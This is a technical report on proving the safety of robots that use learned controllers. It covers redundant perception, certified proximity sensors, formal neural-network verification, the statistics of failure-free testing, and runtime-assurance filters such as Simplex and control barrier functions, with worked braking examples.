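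3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about four in a billion.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The rate of missed obstacles is then 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, compared with a limit of 10⁻⁷.

With these inputs, a single module would miss an obstacle about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. Gleirscher and colleagues give a lower figure, 6 × 10⁻⁵, but both are hundreds of times over the limit. The design therefore depends on combining the modules and on their misses being independent. If only three in 100,000 of a channel's misses were shared by all six channels, those misses alone would reach the limit.

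Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence. For each picture, engineers find the pixels that determined each channel's decision, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. The test could reveal channels that work in similar ways, but it would not establish independence to the level the calculation needs, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object in poor light.

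Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera at once. The design assumes that at least one channel in a module will detect the degraded images and raise a fault, which stops the train. The analysis covers missed obstacles but leaves out unnecessary braking, which would become more frequent with six channels because a false alarm from any of them can stop the train.

Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for remaining errors in a trained network.

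### Person detection beside a robot arm

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for a more recent design, a system from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. Three ceiling cameras cover the area from different angles, so that a person hidden from one may be visible to another. A neural network detects people and driverless vehicles, and a conventional program detects movement in case the network misses someone.

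The team tested the detection on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people. It missed 1,897 people, or 25.2%. The test set was deliberately difficult and included people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the miss rate in ordinary work would probably be lower.

The target was PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine successive frames would meet this target, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They state that this holds only if the frames are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic errors.

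Successive frames from a factory camera are unlikely to meet that condition. The team's examples of difficult cases include a person bending down to tie a shoe and another mostly hidden behind a box. Both would look much the same for far longer than nine frames, so a network that misses them in the first frame will probably miss them in the ninth.

The calculation also compares a probability per group of frames with a limit per hour. At ten people an hour, a miss probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per person would give 4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, which is four times the PL b limit, even if the frames were independent.

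The motion detector provides more independence than extra frames because it does not need to recognise a human shape. It could detect someone in a fire protection suit whom the network fails to recognise. But it needs movement, so both methods could miss a person lying still on the floor. Kurzidem and colleagues planned to evaluate further measures in the next round of development.

### Losing a sensor in one direction

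A vehicle may have enough working sensors overall but too few facing the way it is going. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, checked a model of a driverless car for this problem. The car had eight sensors, a mix of cameras, LiDARs and radars. After each type of fault, a program calculated how much of each ability remained for the whole car, and then for the front, rear, left and right separately.

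The car passed every whole-vehicle check but failed six of the directional checks. The worst case was estimating the speed of objects ahead after losing all radar in fog. In the model, radar scores 1.00 for measuring relative speed, LiDAR 0.55 and a camera 0.40. Fog reduces the LiDAR score to 0.33 and the camera score to 0.18, so these sensors are poor substitutes for radar even when they all work.

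The design passed once Ferreira and Fallahi had the car make a controlled stop when it lost all its cameras, LiDARs or radars, instead of driving on. Stopping requires less sensing than driving on. A warehouse robot that can safely stop at any moment benefits in the same way, since its remaining sensors only need to support the stop.

All the scores in the model are invented, so the six failures do not describe any real car. The formula that combines overlapping sensors also leaves out common causes of failure, which engineers would have to model separately. A robot maker could still use the method by replacing the scores with measurements and checking each direction.

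### What certified sensors offer

Certified proximity sensors have a simpler task than any of these systems. They detect whether something is inside a set zone and switch off a safety output if it is. Safety laser scanners, like the one on the warehouse robot, are the usual choice for mobile robots, although they cover only a single plane.

The ADAR One, from the Norwegian company Sonair, sends out ultrasonic pulses to detect objects in a three-dimensional zone. It calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, and its direction from small differences in when the echo reaches each receiver in an array. According to Sonair's *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026), it can detect a torso up to 3 m away and a leg up to 2.5 m away, with shorter ranges towards the sides. Its fastest response time is 112 milliseconds.

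exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), issued by a testing company on 29 June, rates the sensor at SIL 2 and PL d. It also shows where the PFH comes from. Out of every billion hours of operation, the sensor has an expected 2,801 dangerous failures that its own tests detect and 150 that they do not. Its diagnostic coverage is therefore 2,801 / 2,951, or 95%. The 150 undetected failures give a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in about 761 years.

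The ADAR One achieves this in Category 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 0, so a single fault can disable its detection. Its tests detect most such faults in less than a second and switch off the output. In the earlier budget for the 600 kg warehouse robot, replacing the assumed scanner with this sensor would lower the total PFH from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. One such sensor would not be enough for a robot arm under the 2011 rule, which required Category 3.

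### What certified sensors miss

The PFH covers only faults inside the sensor, so the maker has to describe separately the cases where a healthy sensor fails to detect a person. Sonair's *ADAR One user manual* lists several. Open-cell foam, rough fibrous materials and feathered fabrics absorb sound, so people in fur or similar clothing may be harder to detect. A box that points a sharp corner at the sensor returns a weak echo, even if its sides are large and flat. Sonair tells designers to run their own tests if such objects matter for the machine's safety.

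The manual also sets limits on use that matter for a learned controller:

- The sensor is for indoor use.
- Objects may approach it at no more than 5 m/s.
- It may turn relative to objects at no more than 30 degrees per second.
- The stated demand rate is four per hour.

A policy that makes the robot spin quickly to look around could break the third limit, so the robot needs a certified limit on its turning speed as well as its driving speed. The fourth limit could be harder to meet, because a policy that caused the 72 contacts an hour calculated earlier would trigger the sensor at up to 18 times the stated rate. The sensor might still work, but the maker could not rely on the sensor's published figures without further evidence.

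Sonair's *Your questions, our answers* adds that the sensor does not classify objects. The sensor therefore cannot support a rule that stops the robot for people but lets it push past boxes. For a protective stop, this is mostly an advantage, because nobody has to define what a person looks like.

A laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor fail on different things, so together they would have few misses in common. Ultrasound can detect a glass door that a laser may misread, and a laser can detect clothing that absorbs sound. Interviewed in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive recommends this kind of diversity over "stacking more of the same sensor", and recommends keeping the certified channel independent of any AI perception. Sonair profits from this advice, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since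 a second sensor adds less protection when it misses the same things as the first. Perception Simplex, a design for driverless cars, similarly backs up a learned obstacle detector with a verifiable one.

### Proving that a new kind of sensor works

The usual standard for protective sensors, IEC 61496, defines detection in optical terms, which suits light curtains and laser scanners. IEC TS 62998 applies to safety-related sensors of any technology. Wessling (2026), in *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, reports that Sonair used that specification to work out how to prove detection with sound. The exida certificate lists IEC 61496, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, so Sonair used IEC TS 62998 as a method but was not certified to it.

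In its tests, Sonair uses a cylinder 70 mm across to represent a leg and one 155 mm across to represent a torso, each wrapped in two layers of corduroy to imitate clothing. The cylinders are adequate substitutes because the strength of an echo depends on an object's size, shape and surface.

IEC TS 62998 has also allowed sensors to be certified for a wider range of conditions. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes how the company used the specification to certify SICK's outdoorScan3 scanner. Safety scanners could previously be certified only for indoor use, because makers had no easy way to show that the scanners worked in fog, rain or snow.

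A camera with a learned person detector could in principle follow the same route, and Kurzidem and colleagues already use IEC TS 62998 to set their performance target. They have difficulty finding an equivalent of the corduroy cylinder, for the same reason engineers struggle to specify every form a pedestrian can take.

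## Can a learned controller be verified by proof or by testing?

A camera network has no equivalent of the corduroy cylinder, so its maker needs another way to account for untested inputs. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, while failure-free operation puts a statistical upper limit on the failure rate.

### What a network verifier does

A trained network is a fixed formula f that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output f(x). A verifier takes this formula, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition ψ on the output. It tries to prove that:

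ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

Suppose a small network takes the distance to an obstacle and the robot's speed, and outputs a braking command between 0 and 1. An engineer might want a proof that the command is at least 0.9 whenever the distance is 1.0 to 1.2 m and the speed is 1.0 to 1.5 m/s. The proof would cover every pair of values in those ranges, whereas a test checks only one pair. A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (a pair in those ranges for which the command is below 0.9), or run out of time.

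Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we fix which side of zero each ReLU's input is on, the network becomes a linear formula. A solver can check these cases one by one, but 40 ReLUs whose inputs could fall on either side give about 1.1 trillion combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

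Bound propagation is faster. It calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that treats y₁ and y₂ as independent concludes only that the sum lies between −4 and 4. This range is safe to use but twice as wide as necessary, and such excess can grow with every layer.

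Better verifiers express their bounds as linear formulas in the original inputs, so x₂ cancels out in this example. When a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, they enclose the ReLU's bent curve between two straight lines. If the resulting bounds are too loose, they split the problem, for instance into one case where a ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive, and calculate tighter bounds for each. This method is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

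### The largest networks verified so far

An annual competition compares the leading verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on four sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that each property covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
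| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| MetaRoom, indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | One scene, with tiny camera movements | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measured quantities | 139 of 186 proved, 47 disproved |

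The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone does not prevent a proof. A change to a few pixels probably leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero, so the verifier has few cases to check. The sets of inputs can be extremely small. In MetaRoom, a typical camera movement is 0.01 mm, which a robot driving at 1.5 m/s covers in about 7 microseconds.

Transformers, the type of network inside a vision-language model, are much harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties. The test excluded most cases with known counterexamples, so it gives little indication of whether ACT's extra proofs are correct.

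For language models, verification has so far worked on single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff study models with up to about 2 billion parameters and write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For very small input changes, the method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified 47.9% of one type of query about the second attention layer of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, compared with 0.2% for a standard method.

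A navigation policy with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times larger than VGG-16 and 92,000 times larger than the larger of the two vision transformers. Memory is one obstacle to verifying a network that size. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, verifying a network with about 4 GB of weights took 27 GB of memory. They tried two methods of splitting the work across two processors. The first halved peak memory but widened the bounds for a six-layer network by hundreds of units. The second kept the bounds identical and reduced memory use by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

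Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could prove that the answer was right and stayed right under pixel changes of up to 2/255. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 was right on 57.2%, and the verifier could produce proofs for 35.5%.

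An assessor also has to trust the verifier. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool won the previous year, so even a mature tool can make mistakes. The runner-up in 2026, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, made none. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would matter more to an assessor than the tool's record.

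### Proofs about a complete control loop

A robot's movement changes its next camera image, so a proof about single images is not enough. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies one of the hardest camera-based control loops to date, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second.

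They divided the starting states, 0 to 60 m from the obstacle at 0 to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program works as follows:

1. It simulates many random starts and looks for a crash.
2. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on every state the car could reach, one time step after another.
3. If these bounds are too loose, it splits the cell or analyses several steps together.
4. It also works backwards from the crash states to check whether the car could reach them.

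With greyscale images, the program proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of processor time. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. No controller could have prevented many of these crashes, because even at full braking, about 7.9 m/s², a car cannot stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues had decided just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours, using a distance network with 98,000 parameters and no attention, the mechanism that transformers rely on. A network with attention and 1.73 million parameters estimated distance more than twice as accurately but was harder to verify. In about 10 hours, the program proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 with the smaller network.

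This problem is also far simpler than navigation, because the state consists of two numbers, the obstacle never moves and nobody gives the car instructions. Including the position and velocity of one walking person would add four more numbers, and a uniform grid with 100 steps for each number would grow from 10,000 cells to a trillion.

### "Avoid people" is not a condition on pixels

Faster computers may ease these limits, but they cannot supply a missing specification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and the space between them, not pixels. For the requirement "stop if a person is within 1.2 m", the set X would have to contain every image of a person within 1.2 m, in any clothing, posture and light. Nobody can write that set as a condition on pixel values.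 A program that could identify the images in X would already be a perfect detector of people within that distance, and the maker could use it instead of the network.

The image properties in the competition avoid this difficulty by starting from one labelled image and allowing small changes to it. But a person who steps half a metre sideways changes many pixel values by far more than 1/255. If the network misses the person in the starting image, a proof of stability would only show that it also misses them in every image the allowed changes can produce.

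Akinwande and colleagues add a second network that generates the camera image from the car's distance and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. The verifier analyses the two networks together, so engineers can write the requirement in metres and metres per second. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce under those conditions.

The verification covers the real camera only if the generator accurately reproduces that camera's images. On colour images from a driving simulator that were left out of training, the generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

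A simpler generator produces exactly one image for each position, so it leaves out changes in lighting and weather. The bounds can still be loose because, according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a wide range of positions yields a wide range of pixel values, which the controller turns into a wide range of possible actions. Variation in people is even harder to specify than variation in lighting, which fits on a scale from dark to bright. No short list of numbers describes everyone who might walk through a warehouse.

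Zheng and colleagues prefer to convert camera images into a symbolic world model, which is a record of objects, their positions and their relationships. Engineers can then prove that a planner never sends the robot into the space around a recorded person. The proof does not cover a person who is missing from the record.

Sakano and colleagues propose a navigation system that illustrates the risk. A vision-language model gives each pixel a probability for every label. The program multiplies each probability by the penalty for crossing that kind of object and adds the results. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a tree and 1 for open ground. If the model gives a tree's pixels a 2% probability of being tree and 98% of being ground, each pixel's penalty is only 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98. The planner may choose a path straight through the tree even though it follows all its rules correctly.

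Zheng and colleagues propose that the perception network output an uncertainty estimate, and "unknown" when conditions fall outside its tested range. Such a contract lets engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe if perception errors stay within a stated limit, but they would still need test data to show that the errors do.

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its five inputs are measured quantities that describe the aircraft, so engineers can write the requirements directly. The competition also included networks used as safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The leading tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six. Proofs about safety filters, which can override a learned controller, also use measured positions and speeds. Proving a safety filter is the most practical use of formal proof on a robot today, but it leaves the navigation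 policy itself unproved.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Testing does not require a description of every dangerous image. Engineers run the whole robot and count dangerous failures. If these occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

At a failure rate of λ = 3/T, the probability of no failures in T hours of testing is e⁻³, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. After T failure-free hours, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T, but they cannot claim a smaller upper limit at that confidence. The same rule applies to trials, so sixty trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure probability per trial.

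The table applies the rule to the PFH ceilings, which a policy would have to match if it were the robot's only protection.

| Level | Rate to stay below (per hour) | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 14 months |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |

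A single failure during the PL d test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that the most demanding applications would need more testing than is feasible. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, which is common for critical aircraft functions, the rule gives 3 billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of combining several separately written programs, because no feasible test could show that the programs fail independently.

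Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to show that someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees T hours without a failure should expect only about a 50% chance of another T failure-free hours. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that the next ten years will be failure-free.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Hess and colleagues cite estimates of this size when they argue that testing alone cannot validate a controller in an open environment.

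PL d is less demanding than the aircraft target. A thousand robots could complete 3 million hours in about four months, so a large operator could run the test. But current policies would fail it almost immediately. At the 72 contacts an hour estimated earlier, a robot would make its first dangerous contact after about 14 hours of operation on average, even if only one contact in 1,000 were dangerous.

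The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match later use, that the policy stays the same and that someone notices every failure. A hundred robots in one building all pass the same glass doors, so their hours provide less variety than the same number of hours spread over many buildings. The robots need a certified stop to protect people during the test. Each time it triggers, engineers have to decide whether the policy would have stopped the robot in time without it.

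### Ways to reduce the hours

Much of a robot's operating time is uneventful, so engineers can test it faster by staging encounters with people. If a robot meets ten people an hour, the PL d limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in 10 million encounters, and the rule requires 30 million without a failure. With one staged encounter every ten seconds, 100 robots would need about five weeks. This assumes that nothing dangerous happens between encounters and that the staged encounters have the same mix of situations as real ones. Driving a few dummies past the camera 30 million times would not meet the second assumption.

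Simulation can supply more variety without injuring anyone. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed complete 3 million hours in about 125 days. The result applies to real robots only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the policy fail. JanusVLN's much lower success rate on a real robot shows how large the gap between simulation and reality can be. Engineers can compare simulated and real failures only when they are common enough to appear in both settings, and then have to assume that the agreement extends to rare failures.

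Even in a perfect simulator, most encounters are safe. If the policy hits a person in one simulated encounter in a million, engineers would need about 100 million encounters to estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Rare-event methods reach dangerous situations in fewer encounters.

Splitting estimates the probability of a collision by dividing the path to it into stages, such as coming within 2 m, then 1.5 m, then 1 m. The program saves the runs that reach one stage, starts many new runs from there and records what share reach the next. If there are six stages and one run in ten reaches each stage from the one before, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 short runs give the same precision as 100 million full ones. The method works poorly for a network that suddenly stops avoiding a person, because there are few near misses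 from which to start new runs.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then weights the results to correct for this. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in dark clothing in a dim aisle, engineers can include those conditions in half the simulated encounters and give each of these a weight of 0.002. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a driverless car, and reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. To correct the results, engineers must know how often each situation occurs in reality. More runs will not reveal a hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

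Conservative Bayesian methods use what engineers already believe. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the policy's failure rate is no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour. The goal is 95% confidence in a rate of no more than 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, a policy that meets the belief fails at exactly 10⁻⁷, and one that does not fails only just above 10⁻⁶, where a test has most difficulty exposing it. The required number of failure-free hours is then:

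T = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)

| Initial belief θ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

A belief of 50% does not shorten the test compared with the 3/T rule. A belief of 90% shortens it by almost three quarters, but the assessor needs a good reason for that belief, such as a proof or a long record with similar products. For a policy that has no specification and often touches furniture, it is hard to see what would justify even 50%.

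### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining changes the formula f, so existing proofs and test hours apply only to the old network. The strict response is to start both again. If 100 robots run continuously and receive a new policy every month, each version accumulates about 73,000 hours of operation. Even with no failures, those hours only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is enough only for PL a. To reach the PL d limit within a month, the maker would need about 4,100 robots.

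The previous version's operating record would help support a retrained policy, provided the new policy is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examined this argument in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020), using conservative Bayesian methods. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old policy met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts add up, leaving 85% confidence that the new policy meets the limit. To keep 95% confidence, the assessor could require 97.5% on each point. The old policy would then need about 3.7 million failure-free hours, and the maker would need very strong evidence that retraining did not make the policy worse.

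That evidence is difficult to obtain. As MemVLN's retraining showed, the total number of collisions can stay the same even when the robot becomes less safe on particular instructions. Engineers can replay recorded images through the new policy and examine every decision that differs from the old policy's. But after a different movement, the robot would see images that are not in the recording, so replay cannot show what happens next.

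A verifier could in principle compare the old and retrained networks directly. The competition's new specification language allows one property to refer to several networks, so engineers could ask for a proof that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a set amount. This kind of proof has the same size limit as other proofs. The retrained policy would also have to behave like the old one to pass, although the purpose of retraining is usually to change something.

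Test evidence does not stay valid indefinitely, even if the policy never changes. Hess and colleagues point out that real conditions drift away from the training data over time. New shelving, different uniforms or a change of lighting can make earlier test hours less relevant. A maker with 100 robots would have to keep both the policy and the warehouse essentially unchanged for 3.4 years to complete the PL d test, and by then the policy would be several generations old.

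## How does a verified fallback controller make an unverified one safe to use?

Evidence about a learned policy loses its value with each new version, so a maker would prefer a safety claim that does not depend on the policy. Runtime assurance makes such a claim possible. A monitor lets the learned controller act only while a simpler, verified fallback controller can still keep the robot safe. The assessor examines the monitor and the fallback, so the maker is free to retrain the policy.

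### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex is still used for the newest controllers. Zheng and colleagues make it the runtime layer of their 2026 plan for machines that rely on large pretrained models.

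Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs. One is slow but verified, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. The system tries the fast program first. A verified component lets that program reorder the list but not add, change or delete items, and a timer limits how long it may take. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

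A robot's commands are harder to check than a list because nobody can write a quick test for whether "turn left by 15 degrees" is the right response to an instruction and a camera image. Sha's solution is to check whether the system would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. A command that passes this check may still be a wrong turn, but the fallback will be able to recover the robot afterward.

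Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide the design into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a decision logic that selects which controller's command reaches the machine. On the warehouse robot, one cycle could run as follows:

1. The vision-language navigation (VLN) policy proposes a command, such as driving forward at 1.5 m/s.
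2. The monitor reads the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle from its own sensors.
3. It calculates the position and speed the robot would have after one cycle of that command.
4. It checks whether the fallback could still stop the robot in time from there.
5. If so, the switch passes the command to the drives. If not, it connects the fallback, which brakes.

The protective stop described earlier is a basic version of this design. The laser scanner and safety controller are the monitor, and the drives' certified stopping function is the fallback. The protective stop uses a fixed protective field long enough for the highest permitted speed, whereas the monitor in the steps above varies the distance with the current speed.

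A long service record can also justify trusting a fallback. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as an operator reset. An unlatched design can chatter, meaning it switches rapidly back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback. This is a realistic problem for VLN policies, which often command the same forward step into the same obstacle. A latched design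 avoids chattering, but someone may have to walk over to the robot to reset it.

### The safe set

A monitor that waits until the robot is about to touch something acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour and two feet away from it. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore needs a stricter boundary. A safe set is a set of states, here combinations of position and speed, that meets two conditions:

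- No state in the set is itself harmful.
- From every state in the set, the fallback can keep the system inside the set for as long as necessary, whatever disturbances the designers have allowed for.

For a vehicle driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, the largest safe set has a simple formula:

d ≥ v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest possible braking. At 6 m/s and 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 3.6 m to stop. If the monitor switches to the fallback at 3.0 m instead, the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, even under full braking. Hess and colleagues use the term "potential collision states" for states like this, in which no harm has happened yet but a collision may be unavoidable.

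The system starts in the safe set, and the monitor passes a command only if the system will still be in the set afterward. Whenever a command fails that test, the fallback takes over, and by definition the fallback keeps the system in the set. The system therefore never leaves the safe set, regardless of how the learned controller chooses its commands.

The fallback limits what the learned controller may do. With brakes half as strong, the vehicle would need 7.2 m to stop from the same speed, and the monitor would intervene far more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this limit for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They prepare several verified fallbacks and switch between them, so that the unverified controller has as much freedom as the situation allows. Robots that cannot simply stop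 need a fallback that does more than brake.

The formula is simple because the example has only two state variables. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the largest safe set numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller must avoid harm under the worst possible disturbance. Hess and colleagues point out that the computing effort grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Faster methods usually find only part of the safe set. Using only that part is still safe but causes unnecessary interventions.

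Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state and checks that the machine reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still, without hitting anything. This method needs no map of the whole set, so it suits a warehouse, where obstacles move from day to day. However, the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

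### A braking example

A safety filter is a runtime assurance component that replaces or minimally changes unsafe commands. Hess and colleagues compare three kinds of filter on the same problem. A vehicle 8 m from an obstacle approaches it at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², but its learned controller never brakes.

The switching filter is plain Simplex. It does nothing until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set at 3.6 m, about 0.7 seconds after the start. It then brakes at the full 5 m/s², and the vehicle stops 1.2 seconds later, just short of the obstacle.

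A control barrier function (CBF) filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It uses a function h that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. In this example, h is the distance the vehicle has to spare:

h = d − v² / (2a)

The filter limits how fast h can shrink. Hess and colleagues set the limit at 2h per second, so the vehicle can use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty but only slowly near the edge. While the vehicle coasts, h shrinks at 6 m/s. At 8 m, h is 4.4 m and the limit is 8.8 m/s, so the filter does not change the command. At 6.6 m, h is 3.0 m and the limit is exactly 6 m/s, so the filter has to brake from there on.

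In each cycle the filter selects the command closest to the learned controller's that respects the limit. The required braking works out as:

braking = a × (1 − 2h / v)

The deceleration starts at zero and peaks at about 4.0 m/s², so the vehicle never needs its full braking power. The factor of 2 is a design choice. With a factor of 10, the filter would start at 4.2 m and behave much more like the switching filter.

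Every 0.05 seconds, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of 30 commands, covering the next 1.5 seconds, that stops the vehicle before the obstacle. If such a sequence can begin with the learned controller's command, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it changes the command as little as possible to make such a sequence available. Since the vehicle covers 0.3 m per cycle, the filter first intervenes between 3.9 and 3.6 m from the obstacle.

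The predictive filter does not need the full safe set in advance. Engineers only have to show that a vehicle at rest in front of an obstacle is safe, and the search extends this small set of safe states to every state from which the vehicle can reach it. Because each plan covers only 1.5 seconds, the vehicle's speed is limited to 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, it would need 1.6 seconds to stop, so no plan would end at a standstill, even if the obstacle were 100 m away. The search must also finish on time in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the search fails, the machine can follow the last safe plan it found.

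### Adding delay and sensing error

So far, the brakes respond instantly and the monitor knows the exact distance. Suppose instead that 0.2 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking, and that the measured distance can be 0.5 m too long. The switching distance becomes:

v² / (2a) + v × delay + error = 3.6 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 5.3 m

If the filter still switched at a measured distance of 3.6 m, the vehicle could not start braking until it was 1.9 m from the obstacle, and would hit it at about 4.1 m/s. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) formally states that a filter has no control over the system during the delay, because the commands for that period have already been sent.

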